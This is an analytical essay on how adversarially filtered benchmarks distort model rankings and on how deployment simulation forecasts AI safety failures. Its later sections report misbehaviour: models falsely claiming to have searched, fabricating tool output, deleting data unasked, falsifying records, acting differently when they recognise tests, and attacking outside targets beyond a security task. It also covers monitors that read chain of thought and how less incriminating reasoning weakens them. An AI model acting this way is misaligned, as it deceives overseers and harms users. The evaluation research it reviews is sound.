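Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. When the test was filtered with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest filters.

The ranking of the models depended on the adversary on all four tests. Stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones on the common-sense tests, but the strongest adversaries badly disrupted that order on MNLI and SNLI.

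Models did especially poorly on tests that Phang and colleagues had filtered with the same pretrained network. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used to filter the test, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

Models may also be at a disadvantage when their ability is similar to the adversary's. On three of the four tests, the weakest models scored slightly higher as the adversaries got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb, so filtering with a weak adversary keeps the examples that break those rules, which other weak models also get wrong. A stronger adversary answers these examples correctly, so the filter removes them.

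Phang and colleagues also tested the models on two datasets that people wrote to fool an adversary model, Adversarial NLI and the questions from *Beat the AI*. They trained the models only on standard data. About half of them scored no better than chance on the first round of Adversarial NLI, and only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat chance in the later rounds. RoBERTa, the adversary in those later rounds, scored well below chance. The stronger models still did relatively well on both datasets. All the adversaries were weaker than the best models in the comparison.

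### How much of the instability is noise

Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable ranks. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or a strong filter may leave so many examples on which every model is guessing that the ranks are bound to be noisy, whichever adversary is used.

The second interpretation must be partly right. Suppose 1,000 examples survive the filter and the models score around 40%. Each score then has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.2 points if their errors are independent. On the hardest versions of MNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so adjacent models in the ranking were 0.6 points apart on average. Their order would be close to random, although the test could still distinguish a model at 45% from one at 35%.

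Narrow score ranges have the same effect on other tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language models that grade other models' answers. Their scores spanned 13.5 points on one benchmark, again with about 0.6 points between neighbouring models, and 60.4 points on another. The paper warns that small differences produce large rank changes when scores are as close together as on the first benchmark.

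Scores on standard tests can also be compressed, at the top of the scale. The four best models on the full MNLI test scored between 90.2% and 90.8%. With about 10,000 examples, each score has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the order of these four was uncertain before any filtering. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) screened 56 benchmarks for unreliable rankings before comparing them. It excluded four for saturation and four more for other reasons, such as the benchmark rewarding models for following an output format.

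But noise can't explain why models fell in the rankings when they served as the adversary for their own test. Noise pushes the best models down because they can't rank any higher, but it should push weak models up just as often. Phang and colleagues found no rises. Noise in near-chance scores is also a poor explanation for the ranking changes on the common-sense tests, where most models scored far above chance.

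Splitting each filtered test randomly into two halves would help separate the explanations. If the model rankings were similar on both halves but differed between tests filtered with different adversaries, the choice of adversary would be responsible. If the rankings differed just as much between halves, the cause would be noise. Phang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Annotator agreement is reported for the examples that were kept. Five people labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and at least three had to choose the recorded label, so agreement on each example is at least 60%.

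| Adversary | Its accuracy on full MNLI (%) | Agreement on remaining MNLI examples (%) | Agreement on remaining SNLI examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | – | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 60.2 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Base | 82.7 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Strongest DeBERTa | 90.8 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

Agreement on the examples removed in the first round stayed at about 90%, regardless of which adversary did the filtering. So the filter removed clear cases and kept contested ones, and stronger adversaries did this more thoroughly.

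Annotator disagreement probably isn't the main reason for the low scores. On the most heavily filtered MNLI test, the average annotator chose the recorded label 73% of the time, while the best model matched it at most 45% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the annotators' advantage, since their own votes decided the label. But disagreement could easily affect the rankings. When three out of five annotators chose the recorded label, another five might well have chosen a different one, and a few dozen such examples are enough to reorder models half a point apart.

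All 18 models date from 2021 or earlier, and Phang and colleagues left out designs such as GPT-3. The scores are out of date, but the causes the researchers identified (shared failures, compressed scores and contested labels) don't depend on a model's design.

### ImageNet-A and effective robustness

Image classification provides evidence over a longer period, because many later models have been tested on a set of images that researchers filtered with an old model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on other sets of photographs with compatible labels.

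A high score on unfamiliar images may mean that a model handles them unusually well, or just that it is more accurate everywhere. In one example, a model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points on the shifted test, compared with only five for the first.

To allow for accuracy on the standard test, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve, β, to 78 ordinary models. For any standard accuracy x, β(x) is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model would be expected to have. A model f with standard accuracy acc₁ and shifted accuracy acc₂ then has an effective robustness of

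ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test get 68% on the shifted test, and those that score 90% get 80%. The first model in the example would then have an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second would have −4 points.

On unfiltered shifts, the standard score predicted the shifted score very well. After rounding, r² was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a newly collected ImageNet test set, and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The model ranking therefore carried over to the shifted test sets, but the gap between the two scores shrank slowly as models improved.

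Results on ImageNet-A were different. The dataset contains only labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr that ResNet-50, a common classifier at the time, got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight additional points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call this sharp upward bend in the curve a "knee".

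Selection alone can produce a knee. Let a be the adversary's error rate on the unfiltered pool. Suppose a better model has a lower error rate e, and fails only on examples that the adversary also fails. Then it scores

1 − e/a

on the filtered test. If a is 12.5%, a model with an error rate of 10% scores 20%, and one with an error rate of 5% scores 60%, so each point gained on the pool is worth eight on the filtered test. A worse model that repeats all the adversary's failures scores zero. Real failures don't nest this neatly, and the pool behind ImageNet-A came from different sources than ImageNet did, but the calculation gives the right shape.

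The knee helps reconcile these results with those of Phang and colleagues. Models below it all score near the floor on an adversarially filtered test, so the test can't rank them. Models well above it rank much as they do on the standard test, but with larger differences between their scores. The strongest adversaries in the AFLite experiments were as good as any model under comparison, so no model was well above the knee. The large gains on Humanity's Last Exam came from models much newer than those used to filter it.

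The stretching also makes progress look larger than it is. When SWAG, a filtered test of common sense, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues treat this as further evidence that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models available at the time. A developer who reports an eight-point gain on ImageNet-A may have improved ordinary accuracy by one point or less. Anyone who fits a single line through the results would mistake the steep part of the curve for robustness.

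In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 language models on standard datasets and tested them on others. Among language-inference models that scored at least 85% on their standard test, the best scores on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%, which were between 26 and 43 points below the same models' standard scores. By contrast, for 14 pairings of a training set with a test set from another source, at least one model scored above 90% on its standard test and lost no more than three points on the outside one.

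In that experiment, the adversarial test stayed useful for longer than many of the unfiltered ones, the reverse of the ImageNet result. One likely reason is that people wrote the Adversarial NLI examples instead of filtering them from a pool, and getting better at ordinary examples may not help much with invented ones. These results are from 2023 and don't show how today's much stronger models would do.

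### The dispute over coverage

Even if the rankings were perfectly stable, an adversarial test could be unfair if it left out part of the task. Bowman and Dahl (2021) made this objection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, with the Dynabench platform as their main example. They argue that a higher score should be strong evidence of being better at the task, so the test has to cover the full range of language the task involves. Filtering can remove every example of a skill that the adversary has already mastered, in which case a new model that lacks the skill loses no points for it.

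Ranking models on an adversarial test set gives developers a bad incentive. A model can rank first by making fewer errors than the adversary or just by making different ones, so it can be "different without being better". For instance, a developer could avoid all the data used to pretrain the adversary, hoping that the new model's mistakes would fall on examples the filter had removed. Bowman and Dahl also point out that one can build a test for any imperfect model entirely from its own errors, and that such a test may not be reasonable.

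Kiela and colleagues published *Dynabench* in the same month. The paper doesn't cite Bowman and Dahl, but it addresses several of the same concerns. It acknowledges that unnatural data and distribution shift are a real risk, so it recommends testing on both adversarial and non-adversarial data, with the non-adversarial data preferably collected from natural sources. If the data depends too much on one adversary, it recommends using an ensemble of models with different designs, each trained from several random starting points. To catch models that forget old skills, it proposes scoring them on every earlier round and on any good fixed test, perhaps giving older rounds less weight.

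How much an ensemble helps depends on the rule for keeping examples. In the earlier example, model A failed on 100 of 1,000 items, model B on 150, and both on 60. If the builders keep only the 60 items that both fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did with its short-answer questions, both models score zero. If they keep the 190 items that at least one model fails, A scores 47% and B scores 21%, the same order as on the full set. This second rule always preserves the order because it removes only items that both models get right.

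That guarantee covers only the models in the ensemble. A weaker model outside it that fails mostly on other items can still rank first, like the third model in the earlier example. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for future models. They assume that an ensemble of good current models will come close enough, but say this isn't guaranteed.

Keeping the earlier rounds doesn't fully restore coverage either. It keeps tests of skills that some past adversary lacked, but a skill that every adversary had may still go untested.

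Kiela and colleagues argue more convincingly that the worst case matters more than the average case when people depend on a system, since standard tests rarely capture the worst case. But a fixed adversarial test contains the failures of the model it was collected against. Finding a new model's worst cases requires searching again with that model in the loop.

Bowman and Dahl would support adversarial competitions as a fair way to rank models. People would attack several systems, and the organizers would compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. Every system would face attacks aimed at it, so none would have the advantage of being left out of data collection. *Dynabench* reports a related measure, the fooling rate, which ranged from 33% for language inference to 44% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these rates across tasks, because the interfaces and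 models differed. For the same reason, a competition would have to keep the interface, the pay and the attackers' skill constant.

Bowman and Dahl would also keep an ordinary benchmark for frequent use alongside such competitions. The two proposals are therefore more similar than the argument suggests, and they differ mainly in which kind of test should be the main one.

Cost is part of that disagreement. Bowman and Dahl say a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and hope that adversarial tests will stay useful for longer. Filtering can save money on label checking because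 items that two models both get right don't affect the difference between their scores. But the test's builders have to discard those items before they know which ones a future model will fail.

Bowman later worked with Phang on the AFLite experiments, which found that filtering penalized the adversary's own network. This supports the objection, since a model can score higher because its errors differ from the adversary's. The experiments didn't examine which language skills the filters removed, so that study didn't measure the loss of coverage, which remains an argument based on how filtering works.

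### A recent check for filtering bias

Benchmark builders now often filter their test items with several commercial models and then rank newer versions from the same companies. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this had distorted their results on *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether chat models uphold medical ethics in Japanese. Language models wrote 3,350 harmful requests, each violating one of 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Liu and colleagues then gave the requests to five other models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept the 1,935 that at least two refused.

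Refusing was the correct response, so this filter kept the requests that models had handled well, which is the opposite of adversarial filtering. It should therefore bias results in favor of the five families, whereas AFLite's bias was a penalty.

Another program turned the requests into conversations in which a user gradually works towards the harmful question. Two judge models scored each reply from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest. The table gives the average score for each family and for three models from companies not involved in the filtering.

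| Group | Models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Not used in filtering (Grok-4, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2) | 3 | 6.17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect real differences in safety. Only Claude and GPT scored well above the three controls, and both are known for strong safety training. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used in both the filter and the evaluation, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. The difference between the filtering families and the controls was not significant in a rank test on the models (p = 0.30).

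This evidence is weak. With 15 models on one side and three controls on the other, the rank test could have reached significance at the 5% level only if the controls had lost at least 40 of the 45 pairwise comparisons, so a moderate bias would probably have gone unnoticed. The filtering families also scored 1.1 points higher on average. Liu and colleagues used resampling to estimate a 95% interval of 0.03 to 2.11, which just excludes zero, but an interval based on three controls isn't reliable either. They acknowledge the low power and the wide interval, and say they can't rule out some remaining effect.

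Without Claude and GPT, the other filtering families average 5.96, slightly below the controls. But excluding the two highest-scoring families after seeing the scores is bound to shrink the difference. Opus 4.1 may have beaten Sonnet 4 because it is the safer model, and its lead might have been larger on unfiltered requests.

A model family could score high on the filtered requests because it is safe or because of how the requests were filtered, and comparing families on those requests alone can't separate the two explanations. Phang and colleagues could separate them because they had each model's rank on the full test. Liu and colleagues could try something similar by turning a sample of the 1,415 requests they discarded into conversations and checking whether the five families' lead over the controls is smaller on those. Many of the discarded requests may have been borderline, so the scores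 would need careful interpretation.

Another option is to ignore one model family's refusals at a time and drop the requests that then fall below two refusals. For Claude, these are the requests that stayed in the benchmark only because its refusal brought the total to two. If Claude's lead shrank without them while other families' positions stayed the same, the filter probably helped Claude. Any effect is likely to be modest, because one model's refusal was never enough to keep a request and the final conversations differ a good deal from the original requests.

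Recent studies have also checked whether scores depend on who wrote the test items, which is a separate source of bias. Liu and colleagues found that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model, after adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen showed no significant difference. In *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand rules about software versions, Gemini also did worse on its own family's items, getting 70.0% of them right compared with 83.9% of those written by other models (p = 0.02). The paper made several such comparisons on small samples, so this difference could be due to chance.

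The bias can also favour the model that wrote the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Gemini, GPT and Claude all favoured their own output when grading translations. When a model both wrote and graded the test, the bias was largest on source texts that were very similar to each other. So we can't assume that a model does better, or worse, on a test its own family helped to make.

Some items in *SemVerBench* come from official software test suites that none of the models wrote, which is a useful safeguard. Every model showed the main reported weaknesses on those items too. For a filtered benchmark, the equivalent would be a random sample of the candidate items, set aside before any model sees them.

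## Deployed systems: hard safety tests compared with ordinary traffic

A company that runs a chat model can sample the standard distribution directly from its production traffic, the requests that real users send. OpenAI now publishes safety results for such samples as well as for a set of difficult requests. Failure rates are often more than a hundred times higher on the difficult set than on the traffic samples, and sometimes one rate rises while the other falls from one model to the next.

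### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, includes two tests of whether a model complies with requests for disallowed content, such as hateful text or advice on committing a crime. Recent models scored almost perfectly on the older test, so it could no longer show whether a new model was safer than the last. The newer test, the Production Benchmarks, uses longer conversations. OpenAI called them "representative of production data" but also said it had designed the set to be more challenging. Those descriptions conflict, because a set chosen to be harder than production traffic will overstate the error rate in production.

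OpenAI had changed the description by March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data". It says OpenAI built the set around cases its models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for OpenAI's flagship model, repeats the warning. So a score on the Production Benchmarks measures performance on an adversarial distribution, even though the conversations come from real use.

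In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which compares four successive models' failure rates on the Production Benchmarks, a hard safety test, with their failure rates in samples of real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows the first and last models in eight of the nine categories that have both rates. The team recomputed GPT-5's benchmark scores because OpenAI had changed its graders since GPT-5's original system card.

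| Category | GPT-5, hard test (%) | GPT-5.4, hard test (%) | GPT-5, failures per 100,000 replies in use | GPT-5.4, failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 9.1 | 16.9 | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 5.4 | 6.7 | 69.4 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8 | 2.9 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
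| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed about half as often as GPT-5 on the hard test for hate, but more than three times as often in ordinary traffic. For both harassment and violent wrongdoing, the failure rates on the hard test and in ordinary traffic also moved in opposite directions. Neither model had any failures on the hard test for extremism, so the test did not reveal the increase in extremism failures in ordinary traffic.

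The hard test is also a poor guide to which failures are most common in ordinary traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on violence two and a half times as often as on sexual content in the hard test, but only an eighth as often in ordinary traffic.

Some of these differences may come from changes in what users ask for. If more people asked for hateful text in 2026 than in 2025, the production rate would have risen even if the model had not changed. The hard test avoids this problem because it gives every model the same prompts. But like Humanity's Last Exam, it can miss a decline on requests that earlier models handled well.

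The hard test is good at producing failures to study. At GPT-5.4's rates, developers would need about 480 hard prompts or about 158,000 ordinary replies to collect 100 harassment failures.

A test built from difficult messages can sometimes predict how much a model improves in ordinary traffic too. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-5's faster model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy in a random sample of replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Sycophancy can arise in almost any conversation, which may be why this test predicted the change in real use better than the tests for rarer kinds of request did.

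Hard tests become less informative as models improve. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.4% on requests for help with non-violent crime and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.7%, so that part of the test can measure almost no further improvement.

Hard safety tests can also exaggerate how much better a new model is than the previous one. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attacks that other models had written to defeat past GPT models, and it acknowledges that this explains the lower scores of Astra's predecessors. Half the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That guards against Astra having learned the attacks in training, but its predecessors are still at a disadvantage if that attacker was aimed at them too. OpenAI also ran a fairer comparison by generating new attacks against each model, with attackers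 that adapt over several turns, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues developed a method called deployment simulation to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in use. They remove identifying information from recent conversations with the current model, then pick user messages from them at random. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and false claims about having used a tool.

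The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates. Because they select messages without regard to how any model handled them, the forecast needs no correction for adversarial selection. They do assume that users will ask the new model for much the same things as before.

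The samples contained about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. They came only from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and API traffic. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had separate sections for challenging and representative prompts. The GPT-5.4 card had already included a trial of the representative-prompt method, which estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not violate the harassment policy. This is equivalent to about 47 violations per 100,000 replies, and the rate measured after release was 63 per 100,000.

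### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues made 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories in each of three releases. Predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The correlation is limited evidence of accuracy because the rates varied so widely. GPT-5.4's measured rates ran from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so even a rough method that separated common failures from rare ones would achieve a high correlation.

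The method's ability to predict which failures will become more common is more informative. Among the categories with a matching hard test, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 and the hard tests in seven. But three of the hard tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they had recorded no failures and so made no prediction. In the other ten cases, the replayed conversations were right nine times and the hard tests seven times, but ten cases are too few to show a clear advantage.

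Williams and colleagues also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Forecasts from the replayed conversations were better in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall on the statistical score the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). They were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer can't know beforehand which rates will change that much. The method therefore seems more useful for warning of large changes than for refining estimates of stable rates.

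The forecasts also call for some caution because the researchers registered the first set one day after the GPT-5.4 card's publication date. They describe this set as a prerelease forecast, but whether that is accurate depends on the hour of release.

In April, well after the release but before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues improved the method and replaced the forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes. One was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. After the corrections, forecasts based on replayed conversations beat those based on the hard tests (p = 0.047), but they say this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

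The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given a much closer forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. When a model replays its own traffic, the requests are the same, so any change in its rate of misbehavior must come from the test setup. Differences between the simulated and the real system accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered less. This finding comes from successive versions of one product, and a new feature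 could change users' requests much more.

Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they typically did between that model and the next, though OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

The method is weakest for the most damaging failures when they are also very rare. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one, but a service with a billion conversations would have about 100.

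Unfamiliar failures are even harder to measure, because someone has to notice them before a grader can count them. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Under that assumption, auditing about 700,000 conversations could rule out new kinds more common than roughly one in 35,000. They have only one success to support the assumption. According to a test they ran afterwards, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

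The method replays only one reply, so even a larger sample can't show how a user would respond to the new model or what the model would do next. Old conversations also can't contain attacks that people invent after the release. Developers therefore still need hard tests for rare and severe harms, or a way to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

### Public conversations in place of private traffic

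Outside researchers can't normally see a company's production traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published.

Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with OpenAI's production figures. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. An estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 replies would therefore be compatible with a production rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures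 from rare ones, but not to decide whether a moderately common failure is acceptable.

Comparing models is a harder test than comparing types of failure, because some failures are more common than others in every model. In the main deployment simulation study, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations.

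WildChat did worst on failures involving longer tasks and tool use, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work. By one measure, errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A public dataset can therefore be a poor sample of current use even without adversarial selection.

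Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how confident the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models in both rankings, 53 were in the same order.

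Phang and colleagues, by contrast, found unstable rankings with filtered tests. Petri doesn't build its test from the failures of one of the models under comparison, and the 11 models may have differed so much that any reasonable test would rank them similarly. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may be measuring general quality, including ordinary faults such as made-up facts. If so, the agreement doesn't show that ordinary conversations can reveal a tendency towards rare, serious misbehaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models, although using a different OpenAI model as judge barely changed the order.

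### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent that edits files and runs commands is harder to replay than a chat. Its next step depends on what the last command returned, and the files and services it used may have changed since the original session. Testing a new model on live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate tool responses in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real continuation and the simulated one, and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses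 and read-only versions of network services.

OpenAI used the same approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted actions that a user would probably not expect and strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. A monitor flagged 73 of these actions for Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 for Astra (0.063%), a drop of 53%.

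The difference is too large to be chance, but the monitor may have been worse at catching Astra than Sol. It relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Weaker detection could explain the whole drop only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch a serious action by Astra as one by Sol. How much of the drop, if any, comes from weaker detection can't be determined from the card's published figures.

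Astra also expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but the exclusion misses any tasks in which a model was aware of the test without saying so.

### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will understate its misbehaviour in use. Williams and colleagues measured this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", a broader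 category covering any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

| Material | Judged to be a test, when asked (%) | Reasoning mentions an alignment test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
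| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100.00 | 0.000 | 29.06 |
| AIME mathematics questions | 99.93 | 0.000 | 1.46 |

The first column shows how recognisable the material is, not how often the model recognised it without prompting. The copy's reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a standard name. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

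The 26.8% rate for scheming tests also doesn't reflect a general habit, because nearly all the cases came from one of the fifteen sets. That set used about 6,000 examples to test whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation, and its rate was 43.7%. In eight of the sets, the model never mentioned being in an alignment test.

Replayed traffic was close to real traffic on all three measures, which is one of the method's main advantages. But replay can't stop models from recognizing that they are being tested on rare and dangerous situations, because those situations seldom occur in the conversations available for replay.

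In an earlier post, from March 2026, OpenAI traced the same habit through the training of its o3 model. During training on problem-solving tasks, with no alignment tests included, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming increased even in a test where the reasoning length hardly changed. The habit may grow because thinking about what a grader wants helps a model score well.

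The post also shows why it is hard to correct a test score for awareness. Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour, and a model could recognise an alignment test but misjudge what the test rewarded. In one test that gave the model a reason to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs over later training, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

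Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given its awareness of being tested and the short time available for testing.

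Two other tests seem to conflict on whether Astra stays within the limits of a security task. In OpenAI's test, the model never attacked a forbidden system planted near an extremely difficult assignment. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult assignments in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

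Astra often considered that the institute's scenario might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the scenario to be simulated, the 60 runs overstate the danger in real use. But the institute points out that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. Recognizing a simulation can therefore make test results too pessimistic or too optimistic, and in either case a model that sometimes misjudges what is real can do harm.

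### False alarms on ordinary requests

Many deployed systems include a detector that looks for attacks and blocks or reports them. Testers can measure the share of attacks it catches on an adversarial set, but they need ordinary traffic to find out how often it flags harmless requests. Users and reviewers will also care about its precision, the share of flagged requests that really are attacks. If a share π of requests are attacks, and the detector flags a share d of attacks and a share f of ordinary requests, then

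precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary requests. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 99%. Now suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million requests, the detector catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks but flags 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary requests. Its precision is under 9%, so it flags more than ten harmless requests for every attack it catches.

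Catching every attack would raise the detector's precision to only 9.1%. Reducing its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 49%.

In the test-recognition results, GPT-5.2 correctly identified at least 98.9% of the material from each group of tests and wrongly identified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. If tests and real conversations were equally common, about 95% of the records it labeled as tests would be tests, but that share would fall below 2% if only one record in 1,000 came from a test.

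The same problem affects the production rates in the first table, since an automatic grader produced them. GPT-5.4's measured rate for extremism was 4.6 failures per 100,000 replies. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 harmless replies in every 100,000, more than 40% of those failures would be false alarms. People could check a sample of the flagged replies to find out how serious this is, which would take far less reading than checking a random sample of all replies.

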